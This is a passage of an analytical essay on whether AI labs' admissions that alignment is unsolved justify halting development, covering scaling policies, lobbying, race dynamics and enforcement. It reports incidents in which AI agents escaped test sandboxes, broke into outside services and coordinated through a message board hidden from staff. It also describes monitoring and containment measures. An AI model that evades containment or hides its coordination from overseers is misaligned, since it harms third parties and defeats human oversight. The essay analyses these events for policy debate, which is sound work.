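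Outside regulation makes sense if governments can do the job better than the companies. They may not, and both Greer and Erickson fear that the labs will influence the result. Greer wants lawmakers to listen to independent experts and affected communities, and to avoid entrenching the largest companies. Timothy Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, also wants regulation but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Greer also wants to protect open source models. Doing so would help against monopoly but could make any later slowdown harder to enforce, because a company can't take back a model that people have already downloaded.

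A campaigner can't justify a halt with this dilemma alone. Its strength is that it works whether or not the leaders are telling the truth, so it can only support measures that make sense in both cases. If they are lying about the danger, their warnings give no reason to stop AI development, though the government might still fine them for deception. If they are sincere, a halt might be justified, depending on whether they are right and whether milder measures would be enough. Greer asks for strict regulation rather than a halt, to prevent future harm and hold companies responsible for the harm they have already done.

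Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* draws the more drastic conclusion in its title. The wording applies only to developers who believe their own warnings, so a company could escape it by saying it had exaggerated. The magazine avoids this problem by adding that AI clearly risks many kinds of catastrophe whether or not it causes extinction. That claim needs its own evidence, and once a campaigner has it, the developers' sincerity matters much less.

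## Do the developers act as if they believe it?

If lab leaders believe that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, they should make sacrifices because of it. They should spend money on safety that they could have spent on capabilities, hold models back, bind themselves to stop under stated conditions, and support laws that would restrict them.

The test depends on exactly what they believe, though. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that he thinks people can build AI safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He considers stopping or pausing now "both infeasible and undesirable". So Anthropic can keep training models without contradicting him, but training them as fast as it could would contradict him, because he also thinks labs should slow down.

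### Promises to stop

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted models into safety levels according to how dangerous they could be, and set out the safeguards each level needed. Under the policy, if Anthropic's models became too capable for its safeguards, the company would pause training until the safeguards were adequate. The policy allowed an exception in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent.

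In October 2024 Anthropic loosened the promise by adding that it might lower its required safeguards if a competitor passed the same danger threshold without equivalent protections. It reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. In February 2026 it dropped its promise to pause even if competitors did not. Time magazine reported that Anthropic now promised a delay only if its leaders thought both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

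OpenAI's Preparedness Framework changed in a similar way. In the first version, from December 2023, OpenAI promised to stop developing any model whose risk was still "critical" after safeguards. The April 2025 version still required a halt at the critical level until OpenAI had worked out what safeguards would be adequate. But OpenAI added that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

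Both companies first made their promise to stop depend on their own safeguards, and later made it also depend on their competitors. Such a promise is easy to make when the condition is years away, so the revisions are more informative than the original wording. We would expect them from a company that was never serious, but also from one that meant its promise in 2023 and then found that nobody else would stop.

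The policies have had some effect. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model might help people make biological weapons. OpenAI's halt clause was first seriously tested in August 2026, when the company announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in its next model, Astra. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the framework committed OpenAI to pausing development at that point. OpenAI described its duty more mildly. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), it planned to slow development until it had the right safeguards, and to pause internal work that did not meet stricter security rules. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after the announcement.

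The clause may have allowed that, since it required a halt only until the safeguards were ready. But OpenAI itself judged whether they were ready, while it was rewriting the rules. Kanchwala notes in *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* that much of the framework dated from 2023 and that OpenAI's models were now approaching or crossing its thresholds. An outsider can't easily tell whether a company is updating an old document or moving a limit because it has reached it.

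Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to resist commercial pressure and has the power to choose directors. According to a passage quoted in the LessWrong post *Anthropic’s responsible scaling policy and long term benefit*, the directors the trust picks will in practice face much the same incentives as the rest of the board.

One defence of voluntary policies is that they can be useful even if labs can break them, because legislators can more easily make a safeguard compulsory once several labs have adopted it. Critics reply that much of what the policies require is gathering information about risk, which doesn't stop a lab that wants to carry on.

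For the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 AI Safety Index, eight independent experts graded eight AI companies on 35 indicators in six areas, using published material and the companies' survey answers. The highest overall grade was a C+. No company got more than a D in existential safety, which covers whether a company has a credible plan for controlling the systems it says it will build.

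The institute campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, so it isn't neutral, although the outside experts set the grades. The method also penalises a company that has a good plan but keeps it secret. But nine months later Hubinger admitted that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence, which suggests that it deserved a low mark. The grades predate everything the labs did in the second half of 2026.

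### What stopped after the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face and four other services. They seem to have been looking for models and data to help them complete the test, according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). OpenAI staff later said the agents had been working together for months, leaving each other notes on a message board that no employee knew about.

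OpenAI and Anthropic have since stopped or delayed several things:

| Company | What it stopped or delayed | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use internet-connected tools | From just after the break-in until each type of work met new controls |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
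| OpenAI | Its largest planned frontier reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on 18 August |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January |
| Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Until its filters against misuse improve |
| Anthropic | Using a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable | The first 14 days after training |

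Forlini reports that OpenAI had never before paused any of its AI development over safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described great cost and delays to frontier research. The company now had other AI systems monitoring its models during training, which added roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. (This is unrelated to the 20% of computing power that OpenAI promised its alignment team in 2023.) If a monitor reports that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

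Most of this is poor evidence of what developers believe about superintelligence. A bank would also shut down some systems and tighten its security if its own software had robbed another bank, whatever its directors thought about human extinction. Work on customer products continued throughout.

The hold on the largest run is stronger evidence of belief. OpenAI wanted to do smaller runs first and gather "more evidence of alignment before proceeding". Security repairs alone wouldn't have required that, and a company that considered alignment a public relations topic would probably have skipped it. According to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed training its most advanced models, with no internet access. If that included the run on hold, it restarted within about nine weeks of the August announcement.

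OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company used its strongest models to attack the new defences. The models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. OpenAI deserves credit for looking for these holes and publishing them. The holes also show how hard it is to contain the models that OpenAI has gone back to training.

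OpenAI has held back models inside the company too. IT Brief New Zealand describes one that, during a limited internal rollout, kept looking for ways around its sandbox when earlier models would usually have stopped. OpenAI withdrew access, wrote new tests based on the failures, rebuilt parts of its monitoring and then redeployed the model with restrictions.

Anthropic first responded to OpenAI's pause by saying that it didn't need one itself, because its safety guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might call for a pause (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026)). By then Anthropic had disclosed that its own models had broken into real systems during tests, and three months after that response it was delaying its next model.

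### Anthropic's fourteen days

On 30 November, Amodei announced Anthropic's delays and outlined legislation. He would like the law to make labs wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve its successors. Anthropic's own waiting period is 14 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) presents the difference as a sign of the pressure on labs to keep up.

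Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. He calculates that if people lose control after six more generations of Claude, and no progress happens during the waiting periods, the policy delays disaster by 6 × 14 = 84 days. He thinks six generations may be far too generous an assumption. His calculation leaves out the other steps, but a fortnight per model seems unlikely to make much difference to an unsolved research problem. Anthropic can use the new model for safety work in that time, which helps a little.

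The six-week delay is a bigger sacrifice. In *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, Constantin (2026) reports that Amodei calls it "very substantial" because the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. The evaluator METR had found earlier that month that AI help made Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast. If so, a six-week delay now gives up almost as much progress as a twelve-week delay would without that help. Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay, and that he will extend it if he isn't satisfied by January.

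Anthropic has also moved staff from capabilities to alignment and security. Parekh (2026) reports in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that dozens of technical staff had already left the main capability teams for this work, and that over 100 more were following, including some of the most senior. The company found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Anthropic was therefore putting scarce researchers as well as time into these steps, though Amodei calls them experiments rather than permanent commitments.

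Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company's shares jumped on the news and were up about 8% in early trading. This makes the delay a weaker costly signal, since a company that cared only about its share price might have done the same. But Anthropic couldn't have been sure of that reaction beforehand, and one morning's rise doesn't show how much the six-week delay will hurt the company if a competitor uses the time well.

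However, both companies kept releasing models and buying computing power in 2026, and Anthropic raised a record sum on the stock market. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests, but says that at other times it doesn't. He objects more deeply to its strategy of staying at the frontier to pull other labs towards better safety practices. He thinks this also pulls them towards superintelligence, and that even Anthropic's practices are woefully inadequate for that.

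### Lobbying

A lab under too much competitive pressure to slow down alone could still ask the government to slow every lab down. Its lobbying is therefore better evidence of what it believes than its training schedule is.

California's SB 1047 was an early test. The 2024 bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, be able to shut their models down and, from 2026, hire outside auditors. OpenAI opposed it, arguing that the federal government should regulate frontier AI. Anthropic asked for amendments, got many of them, and then wrote to the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but he vetoed it.

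A milder bill, SB 53, became law in 2025. It requires large developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed it before it passed. OpenAI instead asked the governor to let companies satisfy California's rules by complying with federal or European ones. Amodei says in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Anthropic also helped pass similar laws in New York and Illinois. He points out elsewhere that some provisions of the California and New York laws apply only to companies with revenue of at least $500 million, but Lawfare reports that start-ups dispute whether this spares them the burden.

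Alex Bores, a New York assemblymember who sponsored his state's AI law, accuses technology companies of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. His example, reported by Axios, is OpenAI's effort to weaken or defeat bills in Massachusetts and other states that would require third-party audits. OpenAI replied that it was working on safeguards that governments don't yet require, including a formal policy for reporting serious incidents. Those safeguards are worth having, but they don't address the complaint about audits.

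Bores has reason to dislike OpenAI, because a political fund financed partly by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, chose him as its first target when he ran for Congress. The fund is also evidence of how developers act on their stated beliefs. It opposes strict state regulation of AI, although Brockman co-wrote the November 2026 proposal for shared limits on capability. (Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side.) OpenAI has agreed to let in evaluators it chooses, but it resists laws that would require it to admit them.

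There is a similar gap between Anthropic's public statements and its lobbying. In his June 2026 essay, Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft. He wanted the government to authorise and inspect any private evaluators and to be able to block models that posed unacceptable risks. In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web, the draft would not require evaluators to have a licence, and the government could block a model only by proving an imminent catastrophic risk in court. The draft would also have overridden some state laws.

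Anthropic replied that it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough". By 30 November Amodei was arguing that a federal law should mainly set a minimum, leaving states free to go further in most areas, and that licensed testers should be able to block internal training as well as releases. He also opposed any weakening of companies' liability for harm. These positions are stricter than the leaked draft in several ways. Charitably, Anthropic may have written the draft that way because it thought Congress might pass it, but it circulated the weaker version in private and published the stricter one, which is roughly Bores's complaint.

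### What Anthropic told investors

The law gives Anthropic a reason to warn investors about existential risk whether or not its leaders are worried. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue a company if its prospectus leaves out an important fact, and they don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. The law has no comparable penalty for mentioning a very unlikely danger. A specific warning may even help the company defend itself if investors later sue over forecasts that were too hopeful. Companies also rarely attach probabilities to the risks they list.

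A prospectus is more useful as evidence of what has already happened than of what might happen. In 2021 a federal appeals court ruled, in a case against Google's parent company, Alphabet, that a company can mislead investors by describing a risk as hypothetical after it has come true. An account of Claude models breaking into outside systems would therefore be better evidence of a control problem than a sentence about extinction. But it would concern today's models, and wouldn't be much evidence of whether anyone can align a superintelligence.

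### Insincerity or a race

The labs do less than their warnings seem to call for. One explanation is that they don't mean what they say. Another is that they mean it but are in a race that no company can quit on its own without giving someone else the lead.

A simplified example shows why it is hard to tell whether a lab leader believes his own warnings. Suppose he thinks the chance of catastrophe is 20% if every lab races, 18% if only his slows down, and 10% if they all do. If he slowed down alone, he would lose his lead and reduce the risk by 2 percentage points. A rule that slowed every lab would reduce it by 10 points and leave the order of the labs much the same. He might therefore race today and lobby hard for the rule. Suppose a second leader repeats his warnings in public but privately thinks the risk is near zero. She races too, and has no safety reason to want the rule. The two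 leaders behave the same way until someone proposes such a rule.

But the race is a weaker excuse than it sounds. If catastrophe means that everyone dies, 2 percentage points of risk amount to more than 160 million expected deaths. Häggström argues that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay that outcome, whatever competitors do. To justify racing, the first leader would have to believe that slowing down unilaterally would make things worse, perhaps because a more reckless lab would take over.

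The test between the two explanations is how a lab responds to a rule that would bind all its main competitors, has a real chance of passing and would delay the lab's own next model. The last condition matters because an insincere leader might support a rule that only held others back. Amodei's waiting period of 60 to 90 days would meet these conditions if Congress took it up, and so would OpenAI's capability thresholds once somebody put a number on them. If the companies' lobbyists defended the number in committee, that would be good evidence of sincerity. Praising the bill in public while working to add exemptions would suggest that the race had been an excuse. The companies could still object in good faith that the rule didn't cover China, but then they should be pressing for ways to verify an international agreement.

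The state audit bills have already tested this on a small scale. An audit law would presumably also have applied to OpenAI's American rivals, so the race between them doesn't explain why OpenAI fought it. OpenAI may sincerely have preferred one federal standard to many state ones, as it argued in the debate over SB 1047. Even so, its opposition is the part of its record hardest to reconcile with Pachocki's call for standards that outside auditors could enforce.

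## Does "unsolved" justify a halt?

Cancer is an unsolved problem too, and nobody thinks researchers should stop working on it. An unsolved problem is a reason to stop only if carrying on is dangerous and stopping would help. So even if the developers are right that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, a campaigner who wants a halt needs four more premises:

- The next systems will be dangerous, or developers won't be able to tell them apart from dangerous ones.
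- Developers won't solve the problem along the way.
- Somebody can enforce a halt.
- A halt would lower the total risk by enough to repay its cost.

Developers' testimony gives some support to the first two and very little to the others.

### How dangerous are the next models?

OpenAI's 2023 admission was about superintelligence, but a halt would stop labs from training next year's models, which may be far less capable. A lab could defend its next model by arguing that it is too weak to cause a catastrophe, that people would catch it if it tried, or that it wouldn't try. Michael Chen, quoted in the LessWrong post *An Alien Mind Jakub Pachocki Warns Us*, wrote that "all three pillars of a safety case look about to fall." He thinks the world will probably get highly capable AI agents that are hard to monitor and whose alignment is doubtful.

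If Chen is right, labs will soon be unable to make any of these arguments. Nobody could then show that the next model was safe, although that wouldn't prove it was dangerous.

Häggström compares the labs to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h. He originally took Amodei's September proposal to mean slowing to about 50, and thinks the driver should stop. But a driver in fog can safely keep moving if she can brake within the distance she can see. Labs can see some way ahead by testing their models, and Pachocki worries that this distance is shrinking. How fast they can safely go depends on how well they can check their models. They should stop if they can't check them at all, or if a single undetected mistake could be fatal.

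### Will developers solve it along the way?

Amodei thinks developers can build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He argues that the risk depends on how carefully developers train their models, how well they can see what is happening inside them, and whether anyone holds a model back when something looks wrong, so the chance of disaster isn't fixed as it is in a roll of dice. He says of the risks that "with the right choices, we can make them very small."

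Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Mowshowitz does accept that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. A bank can make embezzlement rare only because accountants already know which procedures work. Nobody knows the equivalent procedures for superintelligence, as Amodei's head of alignment science has admitted. Amodei may still be right that such procedures exist.

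He proposes legislation as an alternative to a halt. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out its five principles:

1. Companies assess the risks whenever they begin training a new frontier model or start using one internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or testers they license, examine frontier models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government can block a release, or training and use inside the company, if the risk to the public is unacceptable.
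3. Evaluators with roughly the same access as employees work inside every frontier company.
4. A speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement. One way to do this is a waiting period before a much more capable model can help to improve its successors.
5. The law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

Amodei's fourth principle could become something close to a halt. He would let an agency substantially extend the initial wait of 60 to 90 days. If the agency kept extending it, labs could train new models but couldn't use them to build better ones.

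At its initial length, the waiting period would do much less. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimates the effect of starting it in January 2027 and applying it to every model improvement. The full automation of AI research would come about two months later, and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work 3.5 to 5 months later. If Anthropic kept up its voluntary 14-day wait throughout, the delays would be about two and four weeks, respectively. The estimated delay from the company's six-week postponement of its next model is only two or three days, partly because its other research continues, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. All these figures are medians from a forecasting model with wide uncertainty.

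Whether a few months would be enough depends on how long alignment will take. In September, Amodei thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress. He doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to align a superintelligence, even if AI speeds up their work. If he is right, Amodei's waiting period would be far too short. Neither man can cite much precedent, since nobody has solved a problem like this before. But OpenAI already appears to be behind the four-year schedule it set in 2023, which counts somewhat against the shorter estimates.

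Pachocki makes a different argument for solving alignment while AI development continues. He says that progress on alignment has usually come with progress in AI generally. Reinforcement learning from human feedback was key to training early AI assistants, and reading a model's reasoning became useful only after labs had built models that reason. He also thinks researchers may need more powerful AI to develop a theory of how models generalise. If so, a halt that kept the danger from growing might also stop alignment research.

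This objection is serious for a halt that lasts decades, but much weaker for one that lasts a few years. Amodei himself calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. Most proposals for a halt would let researchers keep using these models. Researchers could study them for years before running out of useful experiments, and labs could reassign people to this work from the teams that now train new models.

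### Can anyone enforce a halt?

Demis Hassabis refused to sign the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause. He asked who would have monitored it, and said that only the signatories would have stopped. He also worried that if chips and data centres kept improving during a ten-year moratorium, a talented programmer in his parents' garage would have a data centre's power in his home computer by the end of it. Hassabis thinks the present race offers some hope because its few leaders all know one another, but after a moratorium everyone's safety could depend on strangers.

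Rough arithmetic shows that his argument depends on how quickly algorithms improve. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every two years, it grows by a factor of 32 in ten years, which isn't nearly enough to fit a training run that now uses 100,000 chips into a garage. But suppose better algorithms also cut the computing needed for a given result by two-thirds every year. Over ten years, that contributes another factor of about 59,000, for a combined factor of about 1.9 million, which is more than enough.

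So Hassabis could be right about a halt that only bans large training runs, if algorithms keep improving that fast without them. A halt that also slowed progress in chips and algorithms would largely avoid the problem he raises.

Scher and colleagues at MIRI propose an agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs and check compliance by tracking AI chips. The agreement would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. Chips are relatively easy to track because very few factories can make the most advanced ones. Research is much harder to police, since a new algorithm can fit in an email. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

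A halt also needs some response to countries that refuse to join. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre with an airstrike. Governments might never have to carry out this threat if everyone believed it, but making it against a nuclear-armed country would be dangerous. Anyone who supports the threat should count that danger among the drawbacks of a halt.

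According to Axios, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that America can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause," and that if China pulled ahead in AI, "nothing else matters." The first claim is a prediction about another government, and Bessent made it while his own government wasn't offering to pause. The second assumes that whoever gets ahead will be able to control the AI, which the developers say they can't promise.

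The two governments have since moved a little closer. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that month on a system for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. By November, Bessent also expected a formal dialogue on superintelligence, in which officials would compare ways of testing models before release. But *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that it involves no commitment to slow down. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, so at least part of the obstacle is in Washington.

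Opinions about what is feasible can also change quickly. In January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". By September he was calling on the whole industry to slow down, though he still considers a pause infeasible.

Amodei thinks the United States can regulate its own labs without losing its lead if it also holds China back. According to Stanton, he wants strong controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, an end to China's remote use of data centres, better protection for model weights and algorithms, and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on another model's outputs). This might work, but he hopes for an extra year or two, and Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. The controls would therefore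 have to widen the lead considerably, or China would have to slow down too.

Lifland wants to find out whether China will cooperate. He would have the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that it was serious. It would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. American labs would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, and they would then go as slowly as they could without losing. Meanwhile, the United States would look for ways to slow China down.

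This plan addresses Bessent's objection without assuming that he is right. A practical weakness is that a government that paused would face strong pressure to declare the talks a failure after a few months, especially if Chinese models were improving. It would also have to judge whether China was refusing to cooperate or just bargaining.

MIRI would probably find Lifland's fallback much harder to accept. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that no team using modern methods could build a superintelligence without causing a catastrophe, building one slowly and slightly ahead of China barely helps.

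### Does a halt lower the total risk?

Even an enforceable halt might leave people less safe if it deprived them of models they needed for defense. Pachocki thinks the strongest reason to keep training much smarter models quickly is to defend against other people's AI. Models are becoming superhuman at breaking into computer systems, and he thinks defenders have only a short time to use the best available ones to secure critical systems. He also expects some people to deliberately train agents to do harm, and worries about new threats such as engineered pathogens.

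The urgent part of Pachocki's argument is about models that already exist, which defenders could keep using during a halt. The case for training smarter models depends on someone else training them too. If a halt covered every country, attackers' models would also mostly stop improving, though people could still misuse the ones they already had. His argument is therefore strongest against a halt in one country. He also says that defenders will need AI that is both powerful and *aligned*, so his solution requires solving alignment, which he says nobody has done.

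A halt is worth having when the risk of catastrophe it removes, multiplied by the loss a catastrophe would cause, exceeds the loss from delay. But campaigners might not get the halt they want. Governments could attempt one and fail, with careful labs stopping while a careless rival takes the lead.

Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10% if building continues, 4% under a coordinated halt that holds, and 20% if the halt fails. These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured any of them. If *f* is the chance that the halt fails, the risk from attempting one is:

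(1 − *f*) × 4% + *f* × 20% = 4% + 16% × *f*

This risk is below 10% only if *f*, the halt's chance of failing, is below 6 ÷ 16, or 37.5%. If *f* is 20%, attempting the halt lowers the risk to 7.2%. If *f* is 50%, it raises the risk to 12%. So someone who says that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone has not yet given a reason to attempt a halt.

The same calculation gives very different thresholds under other assumptions:

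| Illustrative case | Risk if building continues | Risk if the halt holds | Risk if the halt fails | An attempt lowers risk if its chance of failing is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The figures above | 10% | 4% | 20% | 37.5% |
| Failure does little harm | 10% | 4% | 12% | 75% |
| A successful halt does little good | 10% | 8% | 20% | About 17% |
| Building is nearly always fatal | 90% | 20% | 95% | About 93% |

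The last case shows why people with views like MIRI's can support a halt they think will probably fail. They have little to lose if it does. For everyone else, whether to support a halt depends a lot on how bad a failed one would be.

In autumn 2026, people who mostly agree about the danger argued over whether unsolved alignment justifies a halt. Scott Alexander, who defends the sincerity of the labs' warnings, coined the term SURA ("stop unilaterally and raise awareness") for the view that careful companies and countries should stop regardless of what their rivals do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, summarises Alexander as arguing that a global pause would be best but probably won't happen, so people should also prepare for a world in which the race continues. On this view, stopping unilaterally sacrifices that preparation because it takes the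 most careful companies out of the lead.

Mowshowitz accepts that a global pause would be best but probably won't happen, and calls this Alexander's strongest point. He also grants that extreme forms of stopping could make things worse if the race goes on, but he tentatively expects reasonable forms to help even then. In a reply quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), Alexander says his own first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause agreed among the companies that care most about alignment.

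In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving thinks Alexander has attacked an unnecessarily crude version of a unilateral pause. Irving describes a lab that stops its frontier training runs, defines the pause in whatever way suits its own teams, moves staff to alignment and products instead of firing them, and resumes training if nobody else pauses. The lab would lose some of its lead but wouldn't let a careless rival take over the field. In the table's terms, this might reduce the risk posed by a failed halt from 20% to 12%, and the halt would then be worth trying even with up to a 75% chance of failing.

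Irving also doubts that labs would find it easier to agree to pause under such conditions than to simply pause. Each lab would have to decide from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals were complying, and companies don't usually act on such evidence.

Vitalik Buterin objects to Alexander's fallback, in which careful labs race ahead, build the largest lead they can, and spend it on safety at the last moment. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) says this is in practice the same plan as that of people who openly want their own side to dominate, because both groups hurry to build powerful AI in the belief that they are the good guys. He thinks people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone acted that way. A plan to race and then stop fails this test because every lab can believe it is the careful one. The example numbers have the same flaw, since they depend on the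 careless rival racing regardless, when it may be racing because it fears the careful lab.

The harm from delay offsets some of a halt's benefit. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. About 60 million people die each year, so if a halt lasted ten years and more capable AI would have prevented a tenth of those deaths, the delay would lead to 60 million deaths. With a 20% chance of failing, the halt in the first example removes 2.8 percentage points of risk. If the catastrophe is human extinction, that reduction prevents about 230 million expected deaths, which is more than the delay would cause, so the halt is worth attempting.

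If the halt lasted 20 years and AI would have prevented a third of deaths in that time, 400 million people would die whom AI would have saved, and the halt would no longer look justified. It would still look justified to anyone who also counts the future generations that extinction would prevent. For someone who cares mainly about people alive today, a halt therefore looks much better if it lasts years rather than decades.

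### Who has to prove what?

Most of these numbers are guesses, so a lot depends on who has the burden of proof when nobody can establish them. Regulators of other dangerous products normally put it on the company. An American drug company can't sell a new medicine until it has shown the Food and Drug Administration that the medicine is safe and effective. A nuclear power company must satisfy the regulator before starting a reactor. The manufacturer of a new airliner has to show that it meets the safety rules, and under American guidance catastrophic failures of its systems should be rarer than about one per billion flight hours.

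If the same rule applied to superintelligence, "unsolved" would be nearly enough by itself to justify a halt. An aviation regulator would refuse to certify an aircraft if the applicant said nobody knew how to steer it, and wouldn't have to estimate the chance of a crash first.

Amodei and the campaigners disagree largely about whether to continue by default. Amodei would continue unless he came to believe nobody can build AI safely, while the campaigners would stop until somebody shows how to do it. The fact that alignment is unsolved meets the campaigners' condition for stopping but cannot meet his, because an unsolved problem might still have a solution.

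Amodei's legislative proposals are also less strict than the aviation model he invoked in June, under which an airliner can't fly without a certificate. His second principle would require labs to submit to tests, but the government would step in if it judged the risk unacceptable. As worded, this seems to leave the government to make the case against a model when the tests are inconclusive. However, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei said in June that more aggressive regulation might become necessary if AI became more of a threat.

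There is good reason to put the burden of proof on the developer. A regulator that wrongly delays a safe system deprives people of some years of its benefits, but nobody can correct the mistake of permitting a fatal one. Still, the rule can do harm, as in medicine, where patients can die waiting for a good drug, and AI is a harder case in two respects.

An American regulator can protect Americans from a drug by rejecting it, but rejecting an AI system might still leave them exposed to the danger from a similar system built in China. The burden of proof protects people only if it applies wherever anyone could build the system, so the argument for a halt still needs the premise that somebody can enforce one.

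The case for safety may also need to start earlier for AI than for drugs or aircraft. Drug companies test a new medicine on small groups of volunteers, and a test flight risks a few lives. An AI model can break into other people's computers during its own safety tests, as several labs have discovered. For a sufficiently capable model, testing itself might be dangerous, so its developer would need to make some of the case for safety before training it. Amodei's rules cover training and internal use, which is a strength.

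The rule also has to specify what the builder must prove safe. A lab asking to train a slightly better model needs to show that this model is safe, and it may or may not be able to do that even though nobody can align a superintelligence. Pachocki's testimony about monitoring matters more here, because a lab that can't tell what its model is planning will struggle to show that the model is safe. So a strict burden of proof would block superintelligence today and might soon block ordinary frontier models too.

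### Who could declare the problem solved?

A halt that ends when alignment is solved needs somebody to decide when that has happened. The main proposals are vague about this:

| Proposal | What has to be true before development goes further | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's standard for success, July 2023 | The evidence convinces the machine learning and safety community | No named body |
| Future of Life Institute's statement, October 2025 | Scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supports it | No named body |
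| Amodei's principles, November 2026 | The risk from a particular model is not unacceptable | A government agency, after mandatory testing |
| Altman and Brockman's limits, November 2026 | A lab has adequate safeguards for the next threshold | Not settled |

OpenAI's standard was never a promise to stop, but it is much like the scientific condition in the October 2025 statement. Neither specifies who counts as an expert or how many may dissent. Experts who think the danger is imaginary might approve a superintelligence immediately, and the most pessimistic might never approve one, so the choice of experts might matter as much as the research.

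The condition of public support is a separate matter. People might reject a perfectly aligned superintelligence because they didn't want to lose their jobs or let machines run things, and the prohibition would then continue even after alignment was solved. That may be right, since the public has a stake in more than its own survival. But the developers' admissions don't support this condition, because they would be just as true if everyone wanted superintelligence.

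Certifiers would also need evidence they could trust. The people who know most about a lab's models usually work for the lab, and outsiders have less access. Embedded evaluators would help, but would still have no good way to test how a model behaves when its inputs suggest it is unsupervised.

Lifland doubts that regulators can avoid contested judgements, given how primitive the science of AI risk assessment is. He would still give the government power to block models, because he trusts companies even less to weigh the dangers of their own work. But to slow development now, he would rather cap the computing power that labs can use for AI research than let them proceed whenever they can show their work is safe enough. Inspectors can count chips without settling what an AI is likely to do. But a cap contains no test of safety, so somebody still has to decide when to raise it.

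Several small decisions would probably be easier to make than one large one. Experts who couldn't agree that alignment was solved might still agree that people could monitor a particular model well enough to permit the next step. Altman and Brockman's thresholds have this advantage, but each step could look acceptable even if the last one goes too far. The evidence required should therefore get stronger as the models become more capable.

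### Which demand do the admissions support?

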